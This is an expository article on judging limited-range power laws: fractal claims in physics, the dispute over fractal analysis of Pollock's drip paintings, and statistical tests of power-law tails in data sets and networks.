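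The apparent dimension falls as the rods become sparser. At the lower cutoff, a box is as long as a rod, so each rod occupies nearly two boxes. At the upper cutoff, there are about two-thirds as many occupied boxes as rods. The count therefore falls by a factor of about three between the cutoffs, whether the rods are dense or sparse. When the rods are sparser, this nearly fixed change is spread over more decades of box size, so the slope is shallower.

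These results hold in more realistic models. Hamburger and colleagues extended the model to discs in a plane and spheres in space, drew the objects' sizes from five distributions, and forbade overlaps. The scaling range stayed between one and two decades, and the dimension hardly changed at low coverage. In *Limited Range Fractality of Randomly Adsorbed Rods*, Lidar, Biham and Avnir scattered thin rods on a surface and found that the apparent dimension falls as the rods become more parallel, because parallel rods spread over the surface less effectively.

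### What the random model can and cannot explain

The model shows that a good straight line over a decade is not sufficient evidence of self-similarity, but it explains the dimensions in the survey less convincingly. Hamburger and colleagues stress that the apparent dimension can take any value up to the dimension of the surrounding space. But the higher values occur at densities where the cutoffs are close together. For discs spaced ten diameters apart on average, which gives almost a decade of range, the model's formula gives a dimension of about 0.6 in the middle of the range. For spheres with the same spacing, it gives about 0.8. Dimensions above 1 require discs packed so densely that less than half a decade separates the cutoffs, yet 84 of the 96 dimensions in the survey are above 1.

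Some experiments avoid this problem. An experimenter may count boxes over only the points where a rough profile crosses a fixed height, rather than over the whole profile, and then add 1 to the dimension of those points. Crossings scattered at random with a coverage of 0.1 would give a dimension of about 1.4 for the profile, an ordinary value for the surfaces and fronts in the survey.

In a random model, the measured dimension should vary with density from one sample to the next. The dimensions reported for porous media do vary widely, from 0.9 to 2.8, and Lidar and colleagues name porous media as a case where randomness may be the explanation. For aggregation, 19 of the 29 dimensions lie between 1.5 and 1.8, close to the 1.7 of diffusion-limited aggregation in two dimensions. Chance differences in density would be unlikely to produce that cluster, although some experimenters may have preferred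 fits that agreed with a well-known model.

A second measurement on the same object can show whether it is really a fractal. In many fractals, a covered point is more likely to have other covered points nearby, and this excess falls off as a power of the distance. Hamburger and colleagues calculated that the chance of two points on their line both being covered is constant when the points are more than one rod length apart. This test therefore shows no power law at those distances, although box counting appeared to show one. If the data are clean enough, the local slope also distinguishes the rods from a fractal, because it dips and recovers instead of staying level.

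### The exchange in *Science*

The survey reached a wider audience in January 1998, when *Science* published the essay by Avnir and colleagues. They were responding to an article in the same journal that had described simulated cracks in silicon nitride as fractal, based on four exponents that each held over less than one decade. The essay argued that this was normal practice and that most of the surveyed results were not backed by theory. An experimenter typically found a power law over a limited range, with an exponent smaller than the dimension of the surrounding space, and chose to call the object a fractal.

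Benoit Mandelbrot, who had coined the word "fractal", replied the following month in a letter titled *Is Nature Fractal?*. He argued that one should judge a field by the variety and quality of its best work, and attributed many of the weaker claims to enthusiasm and imperfect refereeing. He also said that many studies had begun with a few decades of data and later extended to many more. His main example was fractured metal, where the range had grown to five decades.

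In *Quantitative Analysis of a Fracture Surface by Atomic Force Microscopy*, Daguier, Henaux and colleagues had made such a measurement on a broken titanium-aluminium alloy. They measured how the difference between the highest and lowest points in a window grows with the window's width, using two kinds of microscope whose measurements agreed over the two decades where their ranges overlapped. Earlier studies of various materials had covered two or three decades and usually found an exponent near 0.8. In one region of the alloy, Daguier and colleagues found 0.78 for widths from 5 nanometres to 1 millimetre, or 5.3 decades. This strongly supports Mandelbrot's claim that a short line is sometimes part of a long one.

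In another region of the same broken surface, nearer the notch where the crack started, the line bent. The exponent was about 0.5 at small scales and 0.8 at large ones. The crossover between them was at 0.1 micrometres if the upper exponent was 0.78 and at 1 micrometre if it was 0.84. Both versions fitted the data well, so an uncertainty of 0.06 in the exponent left the crossover uncertain by a factor of ten.

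Later work also limited where the exponent of roughly 0.8 applies. In *Scaling exponents for fracture surfaces in homogenous glass and glassy ceramics*, Bonamy, Ponson and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.75 in glass but 0.4 in the ceramics. According to *Intermittency and roughening in the failure of brittle heterogeneous materials* (2009), the higher exponent holds only up to the size of the process zone, the damaged region around the tip of a crack. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) describes an emerging consensus that, at larger scales, the roughness in one direction grows only logarithmically rather than as a power law. The exponent of roughly 0.8 therefore still describes small scales, but a straight line over five decades did not show that it applied to cracks at every scale.

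Mandelbrot's other examples were errors in data transmission, over seven to nine decades, and financial prices, over three to four. The survey sets these aside because a record in time can be extended at will. That is fair for a survey of objects in space, but it doesn't count against his broader point that some natural power laws hold over a long range.

The other letter came from the physicist Peter Pfeifer, a former collaborator of Avnir's. He objected that establishing a fractal takes much more than fitting a line and counting the decades it spans. He and Avnir had published fractals with ranges of less than a decade, but in critical cases they had checked the fractal hypothesis against all the available data. Pfeifer had also developed criteria for telling a power law from a crossover. He added that averaging 96 power laws was a poor way to find out whether nature is fractal.

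The random rods support Pfeifer's first point, because a second kind of measurement shows that they are not fractal and the length of the line does not. His second point is right about nature but not about the literature. The survey measured the usual evidence for a published claim of fractality, and a few carefully tested cases do not change what is usual. If most experimenters had run the checks he describes, their conclusions would rest on more than the plots. The essay's remark that most of the results lacked a theory suggests that such checks were uncommon, though the survey gives no count of the papers that included them.

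### Coastlines and areas

In their response to the two letters, the authors of the survey turned to the best-known example in the field. Lewis Fry Richardson had measured coasts and land frontiers by walking a pair of dividers along a map and counting the steps. With shorter steps, the dividers follow more of the bays and headlands, so the total length increases. Richardson found that the length L depends on the step G as

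L(G) = F·G^(1−D),

where F is a constant. Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain?*, interpreted D as a fractional dimension. The west coast of Britain had a D of 1.25, the land frontier between Spain and Portugal 1.14, and the coast of South Africa, one of the smoothest in the atlas, 1.02.

Richardson's lines cover between one and two decades and average about 1.3, the same as in the survey. Over 1.3 decades, a D of 1.25 means the measured length roughly doubles between the longest step and the shortest. For South Africa it grows by about 6%. The survey team argued that if these coastlines count as fractals, so do all 96 of their examples.

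This shows that a consistent standard based on range cannot include the coastlines and exclude the rest, but it leaves open whether to include them all or none. In 1967, Mandelbrot wrote that "the most that can be said with perfect safety" was that Richardson's law was compatible with random, self-similar coastlines. He preferred the stronger reading because, he argued, scientists have to be content with less than perfect truths.

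The authors of the survey also disputed some of the wide ranges in the literature, because the plots had area on one axis. One way to measure the dimension of a jagged outline is to compare the perimeters P and areas A of many patches of different sizes, such as clouds. If the patches are w wide and equally jagged, and one measures all the perimeters at the same resolution, then A grows as w² and P as w^D. Eliminating w gives

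P ∝ A^(D/2).

Klinkenberg's review of methods for measuring fractals lists the same relation with the axes swapped, so that the slope is 2/D. Either version gives the correct dimension, but counting decades of area overstates the range of widths. A patch ten times as wide has a hundred times the area, so four decades of area are only two decades of width.

Mandelbrot's 1984 study of metal fracture used this method, so its apparent four decades were really two. A famous plot of clouds covered six decades of area, or three of width, as its author said in the text. Those three came from combining radar data and satellite pictures, which each covered about two decades and partly overlapped. The correction weakens two of the standard examples of wide-range fractals, but not the later measurement on the titanium-aluminium alloy, which used width directly.

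The choice of logarithm base can similarly mislead, because a single decade spans 2.3 units on a natural-log axis and 3.3 on a base-2 axis. Lidar and colleagues urged everyone to report ranges in base 10 for this reason.

### Whether a narrow-range exponent is still useful

Mandelbrot's letter also pointed out that Avnir had published many fractals based on a decade or less, and suggested that he was now withdrawing them. Avnir and his co-authors answered that he was not, and that the exponents were useful whether or not the objects deserved to be called fractals. In their essay, they had argued that a power law condenses a complicated shape into a simple formula, that it lets experimenters relate a material's structure to how it formed and how it performs, and that often the only alternative is to throw the data away. They accepted "fractal" as a label for an object that follows a power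 law over a limited range, partly because it was too late to change the habit.

Pfeifer complained that the essay was inconsistent because it discredited limited ranges, allowed the label "fractal" and then called the question secondary. The position is more coherent than he allowed, because a slope reported with its range can summarize the data accurately even if they don't follow a power law. A chemist who compares the surfaces of two catalysts over the same range of sizes can learn which is rougher without settling whether either is a fractal.

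The exponent's usefulness depends on reporting the range over which it was fitted. For the random rods at a coverage of 0.01, a fit over the full two decades gives an exponent of 0.22, and a fit over the middle decade gives 0.16. If two laboratories measured identical samples over these different ranges, they would report a difference in structure that does not exist. The number of rods and their length also summarize the sample better than an exponent does, because they predict the box count at every scale, including those beyond the cutoffs. Someone who has only the log-log plot cannot know that this description is available.

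## Pollock's drip paintings

Jackson Pollock, an American painter who died in 1956, made his best-known works by pouring and dripping paint onto canvases laid on the floor. In 1999, the physicists Richard Taylor, Adam Micolich and David Jonas published box counts of these paintings in *Nature*. They concluded that the patterns were fractal and that Pollock had refined them over time. Physics World's *Fractals determine date of paintings* (1999) reported that the dimension rose from nearly 1.0 in 1943 to 1.72 in 1952. A Pollock can sell for more than $100 million, and within a few years of the *Nature* paper Taylor was using the same kind of measurement to judge whether disputed paintings were genuine.

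### Two lines on one plot

The box-counting plot of a Pollock painting bends, so Taylor's group fitted two straight lines to it, which meet at a transition length L_T, often around 5 centimetres. They attributed the slope above L_T, called D_L, to Pollock's movements around the canvas. They attributed the slope below it, D_D, to the way the paint dripped and splattered. The L in D_L stands for Lévy flight, a random motion that mixes many short steps with occasional very long ones. According to *On Multifractal Structure in Non-Representational Art*, D_L was generally larger than D_D and tended toward 2.

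When two lines are fitted, each covers only part of the range. *Blue Poles* (1952), one of Pollock's largest works, is 2.1 metres high. If its finest marks are about 1 millimetre wide, the boxes can span at most 3.3 decades, and a break at 5 centimetres leaves 1.7 decades below it and 1.6 above. These are upper limits, because only a few of the largest boxes fit on the canvas. Each segment could still be longer than the 1.3 decades typical of the physics survey. The ranges are much shorter for smaller paintings. For *Free Form* (1946), which measures 49 by 36 centimetres, a later analysis used boxes from 0.1 to 4.5 centimetres. A break at 1 centimetre leaves one decade below it and two-thirds of a decade above. Over such short ranges, two straight lines can also fit a curve that bends smoothly.

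A pattern need not be fractal to have a D_L close to 2. Once the boxes are wider than most of the gaps between trails of paint, nearly every box is occupied, as with the random rods, and the slope is that of a filled plane.

A square grid of thin ruled lines illustrates this. If the lines are a distance s apart and the boxes have width ε, smaller than s, the average local slope is 2/(2 − ε/s). For lines 5 centimetres apart, the slope rises from 1.05 with half-centimetre boxes to 2 with 5-centimetre boxes, and stays at 2 for larger boxes. A grid of straight lines therefore has a lower slope at small scales and a higher one at large scales, with a transition several centimetres wide.

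### A test of authorship

*The facts about Pollock's fractals*, a timeline on Taylor's website, credits the art conservator Jim Coddington with proposing in 1999 that fractal analysis might help to authenticate Pollocks. Taylor told Discover, in *Pollock's Fractals*, that he could date any Pollock canvas to within a year. A rise of 0.72 in nine years averages 0.08 a year, so dating a canvas that precisely would require very small measurement errors and little variation among paintings from the same year.

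The best-known case began in 2003 with the discovery of 32 unknown drip paintings, now called the Matter collection. The Pollock-Krasner Foundation, which represents the estates of Pollock and his wife, commissioned Taylor to examine six of them, and none matched his fractal criteria. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2007), in *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis*, summarise the criteria as follows:

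1. The plot has two slopes, and D_D is smaller than D_L.
2. The transition length L_T is more than 1 centimetre.
3. The points scatter around the fitted lines with a standard deviation, χ, below 0.026. In natural logarithms, this is about 2.6% of the box count.
4. In a painting with several colours, each coloured layer and the whole painting meet the first three conditions.

A looser version, called force-fitting, fixes the break above 1 centimetre and checks the other conditions.

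Taylor's group based the published criteria on 14 of the roughly 180 paintings Pollock made this way, a small sample for setting limits. If the limit on χ were the highest value among the 14, a fifteenth genuine Pollock, equally likely to rank anywhere among the 15, would have a 1 in 15 chance of exceeding it. Each further limit and each extra layer of colour adds another way for a genuine painting to fail. The 14 paintings can't be used to estimate how often genuine paintings fail, because the criteria were fitted to them.

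Later pigment analysis found that some paints in the Matter collection dated from after Pollock's death, which supports Taylor's verdict. But a test that rejected nearly every painting would also have rejected those six.

### The star drawing

Katherine Jones-Smith and Harsh Mathur, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, published a short critique in *Nature* in 2006. A version posted later, *Never mind the Pollocks* (2009), describes several sketches made freehand in Photoshop with a mouse. One, *Untitled 5*, is a crude drawing of stars. Its box counts over 1.9 decades fit two lines with slopes of 1.53 and 1.84, and χ is 0.022. The break is at about 55 pixels, with roughly 1.2 decades below it and 0.7 above. The drawing met all the criteria that Taylor's group had made public. "Either Taylor is wrong, or Kate's drawings are worth $40 million," Mathur told Science News, in *Fractal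 or Fake?*. Whether L_T exceeds 1 centimetre depends on how large the drawing is printed, because a picture on a screen has no size in centimetres.

They also simulated a 100-step random walk with a typical step length, so it was not a Lévy flight. Box counting over 1.4 decades gave a good straight line with a slope of 1.35, although a long walk of this kind has dimension 2. A slope fitted over such a range therefore can't show that Pollock moved in Lévy flights.

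Jones-Smith and Mathur argued that each segment was too short to establish a power law, since both sides of the exchange in *Science* had agreed that this takes more than one or two decades. They overstated the agreement, because Avnir and his co-authors were willing to call an object fractal over a limited range. The drawing and the random walk are stronger arguments than the number of decades, because they show that a pattern can pass the test without the structure or the motion it was supposed to detect.

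The noise limit does not help to identify fractals either, because a low χ is not a sign of a high-quality fractal. Jones-Smith and colleagues calculated that χ shrinks toward zero for a plain line segment as one adds more and smaller boxes, but it does not do so for an exact fractal dust.

### Seven paintings

For the longer paper, the critics tested three undisputed Pollocks, two paintings from the Matter collection, and two they had commissioned from the local artists Alexandra Ash and Michael Hallen. The table gives the box widths for the first of their two methods of separating colours.

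| Painting | Painter | Box widths (cm) | Decades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Free Form* | Pollock | 0.1–4.5 | 1.7 | Passes only with force-fitting |
| *The Wooden Horse* | Pollock | 0.8–14.2 | 1.2 | Fails; D_D exceeds D_L in two layers |
| *Untitled* (about 1950) | Pollock | 0.1–2.7 | 1.4 | Fails; D_D exceeds D_L |
| *Untitled 1* | Disputed | 0.2–3.1 | 1.2 | Passes only with force-fitting |
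| *Untitled 14* | Disputed | 0.2–3.1 | 1.2 | Fails; D_D exceeds D_L in two layers |
| *Number 8, 2007* | Ash and Hallen | 0.9–15.3 | 1.2 | Passes |
| *Composition with Red and Black* | Ash and Hallen | 0.3–16.4 | 1.7 | Passes |

Even with force-fitting, the criteria misjudged four of the five paintings whose origin was certain. Five paintings are too few to estimate an error rate, and the critics did not choose them at random, since they picked the two imitations from a set of nine because the colours were relatively easy to separate. Still, a test that is right 90% of the time would misjudge four or more paintings in only about one of every 2,000 sets of five.

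The evidence is weaker for *The Wooden Horse* than for *Untitled*. The digital image of *The Wooden Horse* had pixels 0.8 millimetres wide, and the critics used no boxes smaller than 8 millimetres, so they could not measure the pattern at the scales where fine drips matter most. For *Untitled*, they used boxes as small as 1 millimetre.

Paint coverage seems to explain part of the results. Paint covers only 5% of *Untitled*. Its slope is 1.73 for small boxes, probably because many of them fit inside a mark, and 1.36 for larger boxes, which span thin trails and empty space. The two layers that failed in *The Wooden Horse* each cover less than 2% of the canvas. In the Ash and Hallen paintings, each layer covers between 17% and 58%, and every D_L is close to 2, as expected when paint reaches nearly every large box.

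The measurements also depended on how the colours were separated. For the yellow layer of *The Wooden Horse*, one method put the transition at 7.6 centimetres and the other at 1.7. For the black layer of *Untitled 1*, D_D was 1.41 with one method and 1.71 with the other. In the trend that Taylor used for dating, D_D takes nearly four years to change by that difference of 0.30. The critics described the agreement between their methods as excellent, which is true of many layers but not of these.

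### The reply from Taylor's group

Micolich, Scannell and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"*, objected that they had never offered a "black-box" test. They said the fractal signature was one clue to weigh alongside ownership history, expert opinion and analysis of the materials, and that they had never claimed its presence proved a painting genuine or its absence proved it was not.

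Some of Taylor's earlier statements went further. *Reply to Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"* quotes him as writing in 2003 that "a fractal analysis can be used to authenticate a drip painting". In 2002, he concluded from his analysis that five paintings were not by Pollock. The more modest position also needs evidence, because a clue is useful only if genuine works and imitations pass at different rates. In the critics' small sample, one of three Pollocks and both imitations passed.

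Micolich and colleagues also pointed out that the critics had reported dimensions above 2, and said a correct program could never produce these for a flat image. Besides the Sierpinski carpet, the critics offered a simpler counterexample, a filled square, whose boxes can be counted without a program. For a square 243 pixels wide and boxes of 10 to 22 pixels, the fitted slope was 2.14. The slope exceeds 2 because the critics' method leaves out boxes that extend past the edge. Larger boxes tend to leave a wider strip uncounted, so the count at large sizes is too low and the fitted line is too steep.

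A slope above 2 therefore does not prove that there was a programming mistake. The same error raises D_L, which makes it easier to pass, but it is unlikely to explain why the imitations passed, because D_L exceeded D_D by at least 0.19 in all their layers.

The last dispute was about layers. Jones-Smith and Mathur had argued that the visible parts of the layers and the whole painting can't all be fractal. Their example overlays two Cantor dusts, which are fractals made by repeatedly removing parts of a line. Covering the first with boxes of width 1/9^n takes 4^n boxes, covering the second takes 3^n, and the two share 2^n of these, so the combination needs

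N = 4^n + 3^n − 2^n.

This sum is not a power law. Taylor's group replied that in certain cases the layers and their composite can all be fractal, and that the layers in real paintings overlap in more complicated ways than the dusts do.

The critics are right about their example, but the effect is tiny over the range of a painting. The slope of the combination is 0.65 as the boxes shrink from 1/9 to 1/81, and 0.63 as they shrink from 1/81 to 1/729. Nobody would notice that change in noisy data covering 1.9 decades. Micolich and colleagues noted that the critics' own fits to *The Wooden Horse* showed fractal behavior in two layers and in their composite. The critics replied that the ranges were too short for any of these fits to be evidence of a fractal.

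### Telling painters apart

The two sides were arguing about whether the paintings are fractal and whether a slope can identify the painter. The evidence that they are fractal is, for each segment, a roughly straight line over less than two decades, which a star drawing can match. Whether or not the paintings are fractal, even a slope fitted across an obvious bend could separate two painters, as long as different laboratories get the same value for the same painting and someone has measured the error rates on known works not used to set the limits. Neither condition held in 2007. Taylor's group had not published the values for each painting or an adequate description of how they separated the colours.

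A more recent study by Taylor's group shows how well a narrow-range slope can separate two groups. In *A question of Jackson Pollock's balance*, Fairbanks, Viengkham and colleagues (2025) analysed poured paintings by 18 children aged four to six and 34 adults aged 18 to 25, made with the same paint on sheets of the same size. They fitted one line to the counts for box sizes from 2.5 millimetres to 31 centimetres, or 2.1 decades, even though some of the plots bend distinctly near 5 centimetres. They call the result an "effective dimension" and describe the paintings as limited-range fractals.

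The slope averaged 1.69 for the children's paintings and 1.91 for the adults'. No child's painting scored above 1.82 and no adult's scored below it, so a cutoff at that value would sort 51 of the 52 correctly. Fairbanks and colleagues did not test such a rule on new paintings, and a cutoff chosen after seeing the data will look more accurate than it is. The slope may also reflect the amount of paint, since the adults typically worked for longer and produced denser paintings. The one Pollock in the study, *Number 14, 1948*, fell within the adult range, so the slope may not help distinguish Pollock from other adults.

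Researchers have also measured fractal dimensions of brushwork. *Боротьба з шахраями* (2026), an article on the news site InternetUA, describes a French method for analysing the fine surface texture of Vincent van Gogh's paintings. A known forgery fell outside the range of his genuine works, and *Sunset at Montmajour*, which was recently accepted as genuine, fell inside it. These results are encouraging, but two paintings are too few to estimate the method's error rate.

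Combining many measurements has given better results for Pollock's paintings. Irfan and Stork (2009) found that fractal features might distinguish paintings poorly on their own but improved classifiers that also used other features. They considered it premature to reject box counting. AlAyyoub, Irfan and Stork (2011) combined fractal features with others, such as curvature, and classified about 60% of a very small sample correctly. Combining many weak classifiers raised this to nearly 75%. The computer scientist Lior Shamir reached 93%, according to *Computer analysis verifies authenticity of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings* (2015). His sample included 26 Pollocks, and the fractal measurements were his most useful features.

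The largest test used a neural network instead of a fitted exponent. In *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock* (2024), Smith, Holt and colleagues, including Taylor, collected 189 poured works by Pollock and 399 works by other artists, 284 of them poured. They cut the images into square tiles at least 10 centimetres wide and trained the network to score each tile. They then used each painting's average score to identify Pollocks, with 98.9% accuracy. The tiles are available as a data set of the same name.

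The 98.9% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Smith and colleagues set the passing score at the value that gave the fewest errors, and chose the validation set, the works used to compare versions of the network, because it gave the best results. They held out 37 other works from tuning, but the reported accuracy combines both sets. They checked whether the network could have used differences in image quality to classify the works, and found no correlation between a painting's score and its resolution.

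Smith and colleagues attribute much of the network's success to fractal structure, because high-scoring paintings get similar scores at every tile size. But a painting can only average the maximum score if it gets the maximum at every size, so the similarity is weak evidence that the network detects fractals.

In both errors, a work that was not by Pollock passed as his. One was a picture made by a chaotic pendulum and the other was an untitled work by Henri Michaux. The two sets contained 95 works by other artists, so about 2% of these passed. If one in a hundred paintings submitted for authentication were a real Pollock, and 2% of the others passed, about two of every three paintings that passed would not be by him. Smith and colleagues recommend using the score only together with a painting's history, analysis of its materials and expert inspection.

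## Power-law tails in data and networks

A box-counting plot relates two measurements, the width of a box and the number of boxes. A power law can also describe how often different sizes of a single quantity occur. The average US city, town or village had 8,226 people in the 2000 census, while the largest had 8 million. In a power-law distribution, the probability density at size x is proportional to x^(−α) above a lower cutoff, x_min. The share of those values that exceed x is then

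P(x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α−1)),

which plots as a line with slope −(α−1) on log-log axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, estimated an α of 2.37 for US cities with more than about 52,000 people. With that exponent, doubling the population threshold divides the number of cities above it by 2.6.

Many of the difficulties with fitted relations also apply to distributions. Scatter can obscure a gentle bend, the analyst has to choose where the line starts, and the power law may stop just beyond the largest observation. A researcher can often extend the range of a relation by measuring something larger, but the range of a distribution depends on the largest value that happens to occur in the sample. Values are also concentrated near the lower cutoff. With an α of 2.5, about 97% of them fall within the first decade above it.

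### Fitting the exponent

The traditional way to estimate a power-law exponent is to sort the values into bins, plot the logarithm of each bin's count against the logarithm of size, and fit a line by least squares. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 random numbers drawn from an exact power law with an exponent α of 2.5 and a cutoff of 1. The fits to the histograms gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5.

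Most of the error comes from the sparse end of the histogram. With bins 0.1 wide, the expected count per bin drops below one at about x = 19. About 125 values lie beyond that point, the largest near 460, and most are alone in their bins. Zero has no logarithm, so the fit leaves out the empty bins. The remaining bins form a flat row of ones across half the plot, which makes the fitted line too shallow.

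Fitting a line to P(x) instead gave a much more accurate exponent, 2.487, but the stated error was only 0.0003. With 10,000 values, no unbiased method can have a standard error below 0.015, so the stated error was about 50 times too small. Neighbouring points on a plot of P(x) share most of their data, as successive box counts do.

Maximum likelihood needs no bins. It chooses the α that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above the cutoff, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

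L = n·ln(α−1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

with a standard error of (α−1)/√n. On the test data, this gave 2.50 ± 0.02. The formula is for continuous quantities. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to whole numbers with the same true exponent, it gave 4.46, and a version for whole numbers gave 2.49.

The standard error of a fitted exponent depends on the number of values and not directly on how many decades they cover, so a precise exponent doesn't show that the data span a wide range.

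### How many values it takes to span two decades

The typical size of the largest of n values follows from setting the expected number above it to one:

n·(x/x_min)^(−(α−1)) = 1, so x/x_min = n^(1/(α−1)).

When α is 2.5, the largest of n values is about n^(2/3) times the cutoff, so 1,000 values span about two decades. Each further decade requires about 32 times as many values. Steeper distributions need more data to span two decades, about 10,000 values when α is 3 and 100,000 when it is 3.5.

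The range also varies by chance. In 90% of samples of 1,000 values with an α of 2.5, the largest value is between 48 and 720 times the cutoff, so the data span 1.7 to 2.9 decades. Even when a sample spans exactly two decades, about 970 of the values lie in the first, leaving only about 30 to support the upper half of the fitted line.

### Choosing the lower cutoff

These formulas assume a known cutoff, but the analyst usually has to estimate it. A cutoff that is too low biases the exponent by including values that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards usable data.

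Clauset and colleagues fit the exponent above each possible cutoff and keep the cutoff with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the observed P(x) and the fitted one. In their simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the true cutoff. Only eight of the 24 real data sets they analysed had that many values above the estimated cutoff. A network of Internet providers and similar organisations had 770 ± 1,124.

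Later work found weaknesses in the rule for choosing the cutoff. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) proves that, even for an exact power law, the share of the data that the rule keeps varies at random however large the sample. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) reports that the rule tends to set the cutoff too high. A cutoff that is too high makes the exponent less precise and leaves fewer values for detecting a departure from the power law.

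### Testing the fit

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data, so a separate test has to check whether a power law is plausible. The test has four steps:

1. Fit the cutoff and exponent, and record the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.
2. Simulate about 2,500 data sets of the same size. Draw values above the cutoff from the fitted power law, and values below it from the real data.
3. Fit a new cutoff and exponent to each simulated set, and record its distance.
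4. Count the share of simulated sets with a larger distance than the real data. This is the p-value. Reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less.

The third step matters because a line fitted to a data set lies closer to that data set than the true line does. Comparing the simulations with the original line would therefore make their distances too large and make the real data's fit look better than it is.

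Failing the test is evidence against a power law, but a small sample may pass even if it comes from another distribution. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. On average, samples from all three distributions passed the test.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the power law with a rival distribution. For each value, the test calculates the logarithm of the probability density under the power law minus the logarithm of the density under the rival. The sum of these differences, R, is positive if the power law fits better. Its expected fluctuation is σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences and n is the number of values. If R is small compared with σ√n, the data don't distinguish between the two distributions.

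### Why a lognormal can pass for a power law

On log-log axes, the density of a lognormal is a parabola. Its local exponent, the steepness at size x, is

1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²,

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of ln x. The exponent rises by 2.3/σ² per decade, so a lognormal with a large σ bends very gradually.

Suppose a lognormal has a σ of 4 and a local exponent of 2.5 at the cutoff. Two decades above the cutoff, the exponent has risen only to 2.79. In a sample of 1,000 values above the cutoff, about 25 lie beyond the first decade. An exponent fitted to those 25 alone would have a standard error of about 0.3, roughly twice the 0.14 by which the true exponent rises per decade. The likelihood-ratio test would require roughly 15,000 to 20,000 values to favour the lognormal even half the time.

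If used to forecast rare events, a power law fitted to this lognormal would overestimate the frequency of events 10,000 times the size of the cutoff by a factor of about nine.

Values of σ near 4 occur in practice. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) fitted lognormals to the tails of power-outage data from five utilities, and four had a σ between 3.8 and 4.5. A likelihood-ratio test could not distinguish the lognormal from the power law. The paper used the power law because it gives a simple index of resilience and fit closely enough for that purpose.

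### Twenty-four data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had suspected of following power laws. The table shows eight of them. The number of decades is measured from the estimated lower cutoff to the largest value. An "upper cutoff" means the power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline.

| Data set | Values above cutoff | Decades | Exponent | p-value | Support for a power law |
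|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in *Moby Dick* | 2,958 | 3.3 | 1.95 | 0.49 | Good |
| US city populations | 580 | 2.2 | 2.37 | 0.76 | Moderate |
| Sales of bestselling books | 139 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.66 | Moderate |
| Followers of religions | 39 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.42 | Moderate |
| Telephone calls received | 102,592 | 3.5 | 2.09 | 0.63 | With an upper cutoff |
| Solar flare intensity | 1,711 | 2.9 | 1.79 | 1.00 | With an upper cutoff |
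| California earthquakes | 11,697 | 4.9 | 1.64 | 0.00 | With an upper cutoff |
| Wealth of the richest Americans | 302 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.00 | None |

Seventeen of the 24 data sets passed the goodness-of-fit test. After also comparing the power law with other distributions, Clauset and colleagues rated the support for it as good in one data set, moderate in ten, conditional on an upper cutoff in another ten, and absent in three. Both kinds of test are necessary because a power law can pass the first even when another distribution fits better. The solar flare data had a perfect p-value, for example, but a power law with an upper cutoff fitted them significantly better.

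Even the one "good" rating, given to the word counts, overstates the support for a power law, because the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The test ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law did not fit those either.

Data sets passed the test partly because they had little data. Of the five with the most values above the cutoff, four failed, and the fifth, telephone calls, passed but was fitted better by a lognormal. Data sets with a narrow range between cutoff and maximum also passed more often. The test rejected five of the 13 that spanned at least two decades and one of the ten that spanned less. These counts exclude forest fires, whose published cutoff is larger than their published maximum.

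More recent studies of Bitcoin have far larger samples. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compared the lognormal with the power law in eleven tests, and the lognormal fit better in all of them. The paper concludes that the lognormal is the right family for these tails. That conclusion is open to doubt, because a likelihood ratio only ranks the candidates, and the best of them may still fit badly. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), which studied the amounts in unspent transaction outputs, gave the lognormal its own lower cutoff and tested its fit. The lognormal failed as clearly as the power law did.

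### The two-decade rule

In 2012, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter proposed as a rule of thumb that a candidate power law should look roughly straight on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. They noted that this excludes nearly all biological networks.

Requiring two decades on both axes is useful for distributions because a shallow one can cover a wide range with very few values. The religion data in the table span 2.4 decades with only 39 values. On a plot of P(x), the vertical axis covers about log₁₀ n decades for n values, or 1.6 here, so these data don't meet the requirement. Steep distributions tend to fall short on the horizontal axis instead. The number of papers by each mathematician, with an exponent of 4.3, spans just one decade above its cutoff despite having 988 values there.

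The rule excludes the worst cases of too little data or too little range, but a power law may still be the wrong model for a data set that meets it. The lognormal with a σ of 4 meets the rule easily. So do the two widest data sets in the survey, earthquakes at 4.9 decades and visits to websites at 4.8, yet both failed the goodness-of-fit test. Conversely, a genuine power law with narrow natural cutoffs, such as that of a metal island grown from a beam of atoms, can never meet the rule.

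Stumpf and Porter also wanted a mechanism, a process that explains how the power law arises. Their best example was the relation between body size and metabolism, which had both a theory and data from bacteria to whales. Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a mechanism when statistical tests can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal. But the mechanism has to predict something besides the power law itself, because many different processes produce the same exponent, and adding up many independent heavy-tailed quantities tends to produce a power-law tail whatever their origin.

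### Testing nearly a thousand networks

The longest dispute over power-law tails concerns networks. A network consists of nodes joined by links, and a node's degree is its number of links. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that degrees in three very different networks followed power laws. They explained this by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Researchers soon reported such "scale-free" networks in many fields.

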